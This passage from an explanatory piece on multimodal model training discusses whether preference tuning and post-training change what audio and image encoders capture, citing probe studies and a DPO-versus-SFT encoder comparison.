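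DMC-Repair is a similar case. In the version that produced the 59.9% fall, Ma and Lin trained the language model and kept both encoders frozen. The language model therefore received the same encoded sound as before and learned to rely on it more than on the picture. This is an improvement for someone who wants correct answers, but the training cannot recover a faint bark that the encoder has already lost.

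Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal state. A probe can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it. *Represented but misread* used probes on language models that had to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones. The probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several models without post-training did not use it in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. Because the information was already there before post-training, a large gain in d' would not have been evidence of better encoding.

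Preference tuning can also change an encoder if training includes it. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of several image models, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples. They then detached the image encoders and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to name the objects in photographs. In two comparisons, accuracy was 1.8 and 2.0 points higher with the DPO encoders. The classifiers did not answer yes/no questions, so answer bias cannot explain the difference. However, these results compare two kinds of training and cover only still images. A similar test for sound would detach the audio encoder before and after preference tuning and compare how well a simple classifier can name sounds from its output.
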